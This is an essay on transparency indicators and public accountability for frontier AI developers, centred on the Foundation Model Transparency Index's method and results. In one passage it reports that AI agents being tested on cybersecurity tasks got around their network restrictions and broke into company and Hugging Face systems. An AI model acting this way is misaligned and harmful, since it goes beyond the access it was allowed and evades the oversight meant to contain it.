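# Transparency indicators as a check on concentrated power over AI

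## Concentrated power over AI and the problem of public accountability

A transparency indicator is one defined question about a company or its AI, such as how much computing capacity the company used to train a model. Outsiders can report the answer, score it or track it over time. Researchers have proposed many such questions for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable foundation models. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. The proposals respond to a political problem in which a handful of companies decide how to build advanced AI, where to use it and who can access it, while the people who live with those decisions have few ways to learn about them or hold anyone accountable for them.

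Concentrated AI power means that a few companies, governments or individuals control the development, use and availability of advanced AI. Outsiders can see some components of this power much better than others.

### What a few companies control

Companies, rather than universities or governments, build nearly all of the most capable AI. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) cites. Few companies compete at that level, largely because compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, is expensive.

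Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute and infrastructure, more than any university could afford. Until the company filed to sell shares in October 2026, outsiders had to estimate the amount. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate, by the news outlet The Information, of up to $517 billion in compute agreements over the eleven months to August. After the filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, gives a total of roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion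 due within twelve months. The totals differ, presumably because these writers counted different things.

Money on that scale comes from few places. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, four months after it merged with Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $852 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Some of this money circulates inside the industry. Seven companies bought Anthropic shares privately alongside the public sale, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help pay the rent, and now owns about $1 billion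 of the stock. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights, such as those over missed rent, do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Data and staff are harder to quantify. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, a small number of corporations and countries control most of the compute, talent and datasets that frontier AI needs. Training data is among the subjects on which companies publish least, so outsiders cannot easily compare who holds what. A company that employs the leading researchers also employs many of the people best able to criticise it. The public has heard the judgements of two such employees because they chose to speak. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories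 of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing whether its safety methods hold up, stayed and said that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping an AI far beyond human ability aligned with human intentions.

Developers' published reports cover individual models at the point of public release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that these reports omit how a company organises its own AI research and how much of that research it has passed to AI agents. Yet the models and agents that a company runs internally can affect outsiders before any public release. From May to July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits on their network access. They broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's engineers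 noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

The same companies decide which customers and inspectors get access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These concessions are large but voluntary, and a developer that volunteers access can usually set its terms. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

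None of this proves abuse, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, grants that the same concentration can support innovation and make advanced tools widely available. It finds the power most troubling where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or get a review. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the longer-term worry that if AI comes to do most research, whoever controls the best AI could gain a position that nobody can later undo. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup. The paper's remedies include spreading data centres across democratic countries, keeping frontier AI available to many parties, and ensuring that the politicians and chief executives with the most influence over the technology are competent and accountable.

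### What accountability requires

Almost anyone can agree with the word "accountable", so it is a poor test unless it is defined more precisely. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained that it had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

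The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they possessed, which his agents entered in the Domesday Books. People now expect the authorities to render account to them instead.

Under Bovens's definition, an actor that is free to give any account it likes is not accountable. The obligation to give an account can be self-imposed, though, so a voluntary audit can qualify if it meets the other conditions. The actor must explain itself to a specific forum, so releasing information to the general public does not count, and the forum must be able to respond.

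Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible sanctions or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks it requires them, because the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from giving out information without commitment. The sanction need not be legal or actually imposed. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because it includes ombudsmen, who in many countries can only expose and recommend, and who rely on parliament to apply pressure. Bad publicity also counts. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her public standing because of it.

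Bovens was writing about public bodies, but his definition of accountability can also apply to companies because it does not depend on delegated power. Courts and professional associations, for example, hold people to account without having appointed them. Voters may ask what a government did with the power they delegated to it, but nobody elected OpenAI. The case for holding an AI company to public account therefore has to rest on the fact that its decisions affect people who cannot escape them. The strength of that case varies with the decision, since running poorly contained agents on the open internet plainly concerns people outside the company and internal matters such as office furniture do not.

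### A minister, a listed company and a private developer

In a parliamentary democracy, it is easy to identify who must account to whom. Voters delegate to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each is accountable to those who delegated to them. The minister is the actor and parliament the forum. Members can summon the minister, ask for reasons, reject them and call for a resignation. They can sometimes demand reasons in advance. A Danish parliamentary committee, for example, is known for making ministers justify their positions before they leave for meetings in Brussels. Although the arrangement often works badly in practice, it is clear who may question the minister.

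A listed company also has a forum, its shareholders, and a legal duty to inform them. Because of that duty, the public now has figures for Anthropic's compute commitments instead of estimates. Investors can question the management and sell their shares, but any further power depends on their votes. Anthropic has created five classes of common stock and offers only one of them to the public, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company belonging to Amodei and six other founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, so nobody can outvote them, as Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, in shares that carry no vote on general matters.

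The founders' majority is limited because, as Zinner explains, the general vote elects only three of the seven directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four, which gives Anthropic something close to a forum that can impose real consequences. But the existing trustees appoint new ones, and on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Shareholders are also the wrong forum for much of what worries the public, because their stake is financial and someone harmed by an AI system may own no shares.

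OpenAI remains private. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that in June 2026 the company confidentially filed for a possible listing but had not decided on timing. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety work, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*. That reason may well be sincere, but the decision leaves one of the most valuable companies in the world without the public accounts that a listing would have required.

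Such a company has the actor that Bovens's account requires, although outsiders may struggle to tell who inside it made a given decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and it leads Rosenbacke and colleagues to ask for a named person on every consequential decision. The company also has some obligation to explain itself, since California and New York laws require certain safety documents, but it has little obligation beyond that. For example, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, frontier companies reveal information about handing their research to AI voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own measures.

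The largest gap in public accountability is the forum. No body that represents the public has a general right to demand a private developer's reasons for decisions such as how quickly to train the next model or how far to trust it with internal work, and to act on a bad answer. Investors and directors can question the developer, but only in private and on their own behalf. Journalists and researchers can question it publicly, but it doesn't have to reply. Anyone can judge the information that has become public. Customers can leave, and a court can intervene if the company has broken a law, but few legal standards apply to decisions like these.

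### Transparency and its neighbours

Transparency here means the degree to which outsiders can learn what a company does. People often confuse it with explainability, which concerns why a model produced a particular output. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) contains an example that shows the difference. A personnel officer rates job applicants with software that scans their CVs. She is poorly trained and has little time, and management encourages her to use the software for every vacancy. Even if an engineer could explain exactly why the software ranked one applicant below another, the applicant would still have no answer from the managers who set those conditions or the firm that designed the software. Loi and Spielkamp argue that accountability is only formal if the public can question the official but never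 the developer. They also doubt that opaque models are the main difficulty, since people lose track of responsibility even in organisations that don't use AI.

A related confusion is between the accountability of AI companies and that of AI itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test as Bovens to AI and concludes that people too often cannot question it, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. That test is a fair one for machines, but indicators of corporate transparency concern the people who build and run them.

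Releasing a model's weights is different from disclosing information about the model and its developer. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. A company that releases them gives up much of its control over who uses that model, so the release shifts some power. But people can't learn from the weights where the training data came from, who approved the release or what stronger model the company has kept for itself. A developer could publish all of that information without releasing the weights.

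Bovens counts transparency as a prerequisite for accountability because it supplies a forum with information, but transparency does not create the forum. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A candid AI company may have the virtue, but its management can stop being candid at any time, and the virtue does not oblige the company to change course when outsiders dislike what they read. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that a record of decisions can make a company answerable, but that the name on it is meaningless if the record cannot change anything.

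The information does not always have to reach the public. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish direct accountability, in which citizens see the evidence, from indirect accountability, in which auditors see it on their behalf. Publication may also have some effect where no formal forum exists to demand an account. Dutch and British inspectors publish their reports on individual schools online, which lets parents compare them. Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

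Researchers turned to disclosure because accountability depends on it, since nobody can question conduct they have never heard of. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* questions whether politicians can write sound rules for AI while they know so little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a recurring scorecard of major AI companies, treats transparency as a means to other public goals. The Index and other assessments use many indicators instead of one because power over AI has several sources, and a company can be open about its compute while disclosing little about its data or unreleased models.

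## How a transparency index turns disclosure into indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most developed attempt to measure how open AI companies are. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT launched it in October 2023 and have published three editions, each of which scores major developers on 100 indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) describes an index as a way to measure something complex by adding up many smaller things that are easier to observe. For example, it is easier to check whether OpenAI has published the size of its model than to agree on whether the company is "transparent". The United Nations uses the same method to rank countries in its Human Development Index, and Ranking Digital Rights uses it to rank technology companies.

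### What makes an indicator

Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what counts as a sufficient answer, and an example of such an answer. Take the indicator "Organization chart". Its definition is a question about how the company organises the employees who develop and deploy the model. The notes require a chart of that team along with the headcount of each part, or its share of the total. The example describes an imaginary team of 63 people. (Its groups actually add up to 71, but it is only there to show the format.)

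The *IBM Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the Index, includes an answer that earned IBM a point. IBM described a line of command from the chief executive through two vice-presidents to five team heads. It reported that 26% of the staff worked in model safety, another 26% in data and tools, and 37% in a group for advanced language-model technology.

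The notes largely determine what earns a point. Without them, a company could claim the point by writing that it has "a cross-functional team." They also set a minimum precision, usually one significant figure for quantities. There are no half points, so a company that names the type of chip it trained on but not the number of chips gets nothing.

Companies can also earn points by disclosing that they don't do something. One indicator covers risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company would delay or stop a release, and a company that states it has no explicit thresholds gets the point. IBM bought no new human-made data for its Granite models, and disclosing this earned it three points, one each for the sources of such data, the instructions to the workers and the workers' conditions. This scoring is defensible because it is important for outsiders to know when a company has no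 thresholds, but it means that a high score is evidence of candour rather than good conduct.

Small differences between indicators can decide whether an explanation earns a point. For two neighbouring indicators, IBM explained that it had not measured the model's risks before safety training because the model at that stage was unsuited to the tests. It got the point for one but not for the other, whose notes allow a narrower exception.

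### Resources, model and use

The 2025 edition divides its 100 indicators into three groups that follow a model's supply chain. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build the model. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired its data, whether from web crawling, licences, its own users, paid workers or other AI models. Eight cover how the company processed the data and what the data contain. Nine concern compute, including the energy and water used and the carbon emitted in the final training run. The rest cover training methods, the organization chart and the cost of the model. IBM, for example, put the cost of one small Granite model at about $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing.

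Another 30 indicators concern the model itself, including its size and architecture, whether the company has released the weights, which abilities it trained the model for, how it tested for risks, and which outsiders tested the model before release. One concerns the overlap between training data and test questions, since a model trained on the questions will look more capable than it is.

The remaining 36 indicators concern use and impact. Some cover usage statistics, such as how much people use the model and in which countries. Others cover rules and their enforcement, including what the company forbids users to do and how often it acts on violations. Another covers whether the company discloses its policy on legal action against outside researchers who probe its model in good faith.

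### From question to score

The 2025 edition took about a year. The team wrote the new indicators between January and March, then sent them to outside reviewers and an advisory board, whose members include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political philosopher Danielle Allen.

For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's team contacted 23 companies in late April. It chose them for their prominence and for variety in country and type of business. Seven companies (30%) agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team then added six companies it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It scored each company on one flagship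 model.

The seven participating companies had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could request up to two more weeks. For the other six, the researchers searched company websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings. They also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search the same kinds of sources. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that, on an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found material the researchers had missed, and on an average of eight it missed material they had found. The agent also returned irrelevant passages, so the researchers reviewed everything it retrieved. This review was especially important because Anthropic was one of the six companies.

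A company that writes its own report can release facts that no search would find, such as an organization chart, and company-written reports scored about twice as high on average as those compiled through a search. A low score after a search may therefore reflect the company's refusal to take part as well as general secrecy.

Two researchers then decided independently whether each answer earned its point. With 13 companies and 100 indicators, that made 1,300 decisions. The two agreed on 89.4% of them and discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus. A company's overall score is the number of points it earned.

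Every company, including those that had submitted nothing, received its draft scores and had a week to send a first response. Long email exchanges and meetings often followed. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators and gained nearly ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. These gains are large given an average final score of about 41, and a sceptic might suspect bargaining. Publishing the scoring decisions is the best protection against that. The team released a report for each company, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The IBM report gives the scorers' reason for every decision beside the company's answer, so readers can check any point they think IBM didn't earn. The team also disclosed that its Stanford hosts have partnerships with Google and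 with IBM, which scored highest, and stated that these did not affect the results.

### What changed between editions

In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies using only public information, so anyone could in principle repeat the search and check the result. The companies could contest their scores before publication, and eight of the ten did.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit the answers themselves. They wanted to avoid missing information, have companies state their practices explicitly and save the labour of an open-ended search. Fourteen of the 19 developers they approached took part, and each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The scoring process therefore now produced some of the disclosure that the Index measured.

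The 2025 edition kept only nine indicators unchanged, made 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and added 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier to meet. Companies need only name their five largest sources of each kind of data, for example, and a company that lacks a figure because its cloud supplier holds it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but because the questions, the companies and the method all changed, that drop alone is weak evidence of growing secrecy.

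The team also wanted more indicators about the companies themselves, as opposed to their models, so it added the organization chart and the oversight mechanism. The 2025 list dropped some older indicators, including the 2023 ones on whether users could appeal when a company enforced its rules against them and whether people could seek redress for harm. This is a real loss for accountability in Bovens's sense, because those indicators covered what an affected person could do next, which an organization chart does not show.

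### The indicators that bear on power

Nine of the 2025 indicators directly concern who controls a developer's resources, who depends on the developer and who can check it. The Index does not group these indicators.

| Indicator | What outsiders would learn | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Internal compute allocation | How the company divides compute among the teams that build and release the model | Resources |
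| Organization chart | How it organises the employees who develop and deploy the model | Resources |
| Compute provider | Whose computers it uses | Resources |
| Enterprise users | Which five enterprises are the top users of the model | Use and impact |
| Government use | Its five largest government contracts for the model | Use and impact |
| Post-deployment coordination with government | Whether it coordinates evaluations with government bodies | Use and impact |
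| Government commitments | What it has promised governments | Use and impact |
| Oversight mechanism | Whether an internal or external body reviews core issues before deployment | Use and impact |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether it has disclosed a policy to protect whistleblowers | Use and impact |

Only the compute provider has an obvious counterpart in the 2023 list, which covered who owned the hardware. The provider matters because a developer that rents its computers depends on the company that owns them, which may also be an investor or a competitor. IBM trains on its own cluster, Blue Vela, so no cloud company can cut it off. Naming the provider doesn't show how much pressure it can apply, because that depends on the terms of the contract.

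Compute allocation may be the most revealing of the nine, because it shows what a company prioritizes when resources are scarce. The example answer in the notes gives safety 15% of the compute. IBM's answer was 37% for experiments with the data mixture, 17% for tuning the training settings, 16% each for pre-training and post-training, and 14% for miscellaneous work. Although the notes call for figures by team, the scorers accepted IBM's breakdown by activity. Outsiders therefore know that about a quarter of IBM's model staff work on safety, but not how much compute those people get.

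The lists of enterprise users and government contracts would show who relies on a developer and which customers are large enough to influence it. A legislator could question a minister about a named contract much more easily than about a general statement that governments use the product.

The oversight indicator comes closest to full accountability, but a body can review a model without having the power to stop its release. The whistleblower indicator has a similar weakness, because a company could have an excellent policy that its employees are afraid to use. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) calls publishing a policy "Level 1 Transparency" and points out that policies are statements and not actions. At its second level, companies measure whether people use the reporting system and what happens when they do.

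Some of the most important facts about corporate power fall outside all nine. None covers who owns the company or who can outvote whom, so the Anthropic founders' special share would not appear. Because the team scores one flagship model per company, the team could also miss a more capable model that the company keeps for its own use.

### Two companies with the same score

A total score can hide large differences on the nine power indicators. In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, both score 40 out of 100. Alder meets one of the nine power indicators, by naming its compute provider, and 39 of the other 91 indicators. Birch meets seven of the nine and 33 of the others.

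| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Power indicators met, out of 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Other indicators met, out of 91 | 39 | 33 |
| Score with equal weights | 40 | 40 |
| Score if the nine count for half the total | 27 | 57 |
| Score if the nine count for nothing | 43 | 36 |

Alder may have published a great deal about its training data and water use, but outsiders don't know who runs its teams, which governments it works for, or whether anyone reviews its decisions. They know most of this about Birch. Someone who looks only at the headline score would think the two companies equally open.

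The tie depends on the weights. Suppose each power indicator is worth *w* points and every other indicator is worth one. Alder then has *w* + 39 points and Birch has 7*w* + 33, so Birch leads by 6(*w* − 1). Birch is ahead if the power indicators count even slightly more than the others, and Alder is ahead if they count slightly less.

Equal weighting is itself a choice, and it gives a topic more influence the more indicators the researchers happen to write about it. Data acquisition has twelve indicators and the Accountability subdomain has three, so data acquisition counts for four times as much. I doubt anyone would defend that ratio as a judgement about what matters to the public. Some points are also much easier to earn than others. A company that doesn't train on its users' data gets two points for saying so, while a company that reveals its five largest government contracts gets one.

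There is still a good case for the simple sum. Anyone can check it. Any other scheme would require someone to decide, for example, how much disclosing water use should count relative to disclosing government contracts, and low-scoring companies would dispute the decision. Since the researchers publish the score on every indicator, a critic who prefers other weights can apply them in a few minutes.

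A single overall score is also useful because it is easy to report. A newspaper can print "40 out of 100" but is unlikely to print the results for all hundred indicators. Bommasani and colleagues expect the Index to make it easier for journalists, investors and customers to press companies, and for employees to argue for openness from inside. But a single score also tempts companies to pursue the easiest points, and it doesn't show whether they disclosed the information a particular reader needs. Writers in a copyright dispute need to know about training data, while a competition authority needs to know who supplies the compute and who the largest customers are.

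Scores for each topic would be a sensible compromise, and the 2025 paper charts them, but only for the larger subdomains. The chart omits Accountability and the small subdomain that contains the organization chart, so four of the nine power indicators are missing. A separate subtotal for the nine would be easy to produce. It would still measure openness about power rather than power itself, which is the subject of another project, the AI Power Disparity Index.

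### Publishing the answers in a standard form

If the individual answers are more useful than the total score, companies could publish the answers themselves. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues) proposes that developers publish them regularly, using one standard form based on the original 100 indicators.

The researchers took the idea from social media. In 2010 Google published figures on the more than 1,200 requests it had received from governments in 36 jurisdictions to remove content or hand over information. By 2021, 88 technology companies had issued reports of this kind. The researchers found three practices worth copying in the better reports, which gather the information in one place, arrange it under predictable headings and explain the context. They also found faults in how platforms report, since the platforms choose what to include, don't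 all report the same measures, and often fail to explain how they calculated a figure.

The last fault already affects AI. When Google compared its Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a standard test for language models, it gave Gemini 32 worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step. GPT-4 got five examples and no such prompt. Both scores may be accurate, but the comparison is misleading unless the reader knows how each model was tested.

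Under the proposal, a company that won't answer a question keeps the blank field in its report and, where possible, gives its reason, such as cost, legal risk or competition. This may be the design's most useful feature, because a journalist can ask about a labelled blank but could easily overlook an omission in a long technical paper. The blank fields also distinguish the reports from model cards, the short documents that many developers already publish with a model. Model cards use open-ended questions, and companies can skip the awkward ones unnoticed. Meta's card for Llama 2 had most of the standard headings but left several detailed questions under them unanswered.

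Companies would publish the reports on their own websites and wherever else people obtain the model. Governments could then collect them in one database, as the European Union does for online platforms. To show what a report might look like, Bommasani and colleagues had to combine answers from nine developers, but 18 of the 100 fields were still empty because no major developer had disclosed the information. The researchers also examined six laws, bills and codes in early 2024 and found that 57 of the 100 indicators appeared in none of them.

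The researchers acknowledge that the proposal has costs but do not estimate them. Critics of social media reporting argue that it takes money away from reducing harm, and that companies use the reports as marketing. A fixed list of questions partly addresses the marketing complaint, because a company can no longer report only what flatters it. The list doesn't help outsiders check whether the answers are true, and social media companies have rarely given them enough access to do so.

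The reports companies now submit to the Index follow much the same form. IBM has gone further with its newer Granite 4.0 models. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, the company has released information about the models and their data in a machine-readable format, which lets customers compare models automatically. But a company that reports voluntarily can also stop. New voluntary reporting by the major social media platforms has declined steeply since 2021, and X (formerly Twitter) had stopped updating its online transparency centre by 2023.

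## What companies disclosed when they were scored

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition came out that December and covered models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) used the 2025 edition's questions in October 2026, so that edition still seems to be the latest. Its scores predate Anthropic's share listing and the financial figures that came with the listing.

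### The scores

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs scored 66, for a top-three average of 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last at 14, for a bottom-three average of 15.

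| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

None of the three highest-scoring companies is among those whose power over AI causes the most concern. One of them, Writer, reported that its model cost $7–8 million, far less than frontier developers spend. Without these three, the 2025 average score drops to about 30.

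These numbers also depend heavily on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 transparency questions drawn from the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act. The 39 models it covers averaged 64% of the available points, and even the lowest-scoring model got 43%. A company's 41 points on the Index therefore don't measure how transparent it is in general. The scores are more useful for comparing companies and for finding the subjects on which nearly all of them disclose nothing.

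### What companies kept to themselves

Of these subjects, companies scored worst on training data. On the five indicators about the data's properties, such as its size and its mix of languages, companies earned 15% of the points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 31% on how they acquired the data. Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

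Companies often answer these questions too vaguely to earn the point. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says it acquires data using "most of these industry methods". Both answers scored zero. A novelist could not learn from either answer whether the company had trained on her books.

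Companies averaged 26% on the compute indicators. IBM and Writer earned every point and were the only companies to disclose how much compute the final training run took, how much energy and water it used, and what the model cost. Ten companies published none of the environmental information. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, developers disclose the least about compute for the models that outside analysts believe used the most.

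Companies disclosed almost as little about what happens after release. They averaged 25% on usage data and 29% on impact, which covers the products, customers and governments that depend on a model. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic did better than most because it published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and research on the economic tasks people use it for.

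Companies disclosed much more where disclosure helps sell a product or protects them legally. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests at the time of release. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

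### How companies did on the power indicators

Nine companies named their compute provider, more than answered any other resource indicator. Seven of them named themselves, because they train on their own computers. Of the six scored companies that did not name themselves, only AI21 Labs and Writer said whose machines they used. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney did not, so the indicator provided no information in four of the six cases where it might have revealed a dependence on another company.

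Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organization chart. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek disclosed how they divide compute among their teams. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no compute points, and Google and Amazon earned only the point for naming themselves as the provider.

The seven indicators on impact include those on enterprise users and government contracts. Anthropic and Google each earned two of the seven points, and OpenAI and Meta each earned one. Amazon earned none, so it named neither its largest business customers for the model nor its largest government contracts.

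The results are quite different for the three indicators on accountability, which cover oversight bodies, whistleblower policies and commitments to governments. The 2025 paper's chart leaves them out, but some companies' scores on them can be worked out by subtraction. Anthropic's charted points add up to 43 and its total is 46. The chart includes all its points for resources, so the missing three must be for accountability. By similar arithmetic, OpenAI and IBM also received all three points. Meta, xAI and Midjourney received none, since their charted points equal their totals.

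Anthropic and OpenAI published their policies and promises but withheld who supplies their computing capacity, how they divide it and how they organise their staff. The published material is useful because an employee can cite a whistleblower policy and a journalist can check whether a promise was kept. But someone trying to work out who has leverage over OpenAI, or whom it has leverage over, would need the facts it withheld.

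### What the fall in 2025 shows

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score fell by 17 points, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies.

Five developers scored in 2024 were missing in 2025, including the top scorer, a partnership that had built the code-writing model StarCoder. Those five had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from 55 to 49, so the change in membership accounts for nearly two-thirds of the drop in the overall average.

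The method of collecting information changed too. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. The seven that wrote their own both times averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025, a small drop. Leaving out the other two is slightly generous, since a company that stops writing its own report has arguably become less open.

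The average change was small because IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points while the other five companies all lost points. Meta's score halved. Of the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, partly because its flagship had changed from a model with published weights to one without.

The questions also changed between the two editions, so even a company that published the same kind of information could have gained or lost points. Facts that a company once disclosed and later withheld are better evidence of change. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) but no longer gave any figure. Meta had disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on 16,000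 Nvidia chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of computing, but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. In its documentation for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how reviewers and software caught misuse and how it warned, suspended or banned offenders. Its documentation for o3 had very little on the subject.

Islam and Zaman avoid the problem of changing questions by scoring old and new models on the same 24 indicators from the 2025 set, all related to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, and both authors then checked every decision. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. Across these comparisons, releases lost 38 points and gained 28.

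This looks like a decline, but the evidence is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely and independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The study also covers only models with published weights, so it can't show what happened to ChatGPT or Claude. And it counts a loss whenever a company doesn't state in the new documentation that the old information still applies, which may sometimes be carelessness.

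An unchanged total score can hide losses in transparency. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two unusually open models, both scored 17 out of 24. OLMo 3, the newer release, gained points for its disclosures about web crawling, the subjects its data cover and its hardware, but lost points for those about its compute usage, its compute provider and the models it was built from.

Transparency did decline in 2025, but less sharply and less widely than the headline suggested. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI became markedly less open. Amazon, Anthropic and Google also scored lower, but the new questions could easily explain their drops.

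### Whether scoring changes conduct

When the Index launched, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, hoped that showing companies how they compared with competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The next edition seemed to support this, as all eight developers that were scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by an average of 19 points.

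Much of the gain came from facts that nobody outside the companies had known. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, counted 233 new pieces of information, an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. Without them, the average score would have been 14 points lower. Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the model under review. Other disclosures were more minor. Several companies stated that they used no outside workers to prepare data, and OpenAI's one new item concerned detecting AI-generated content.

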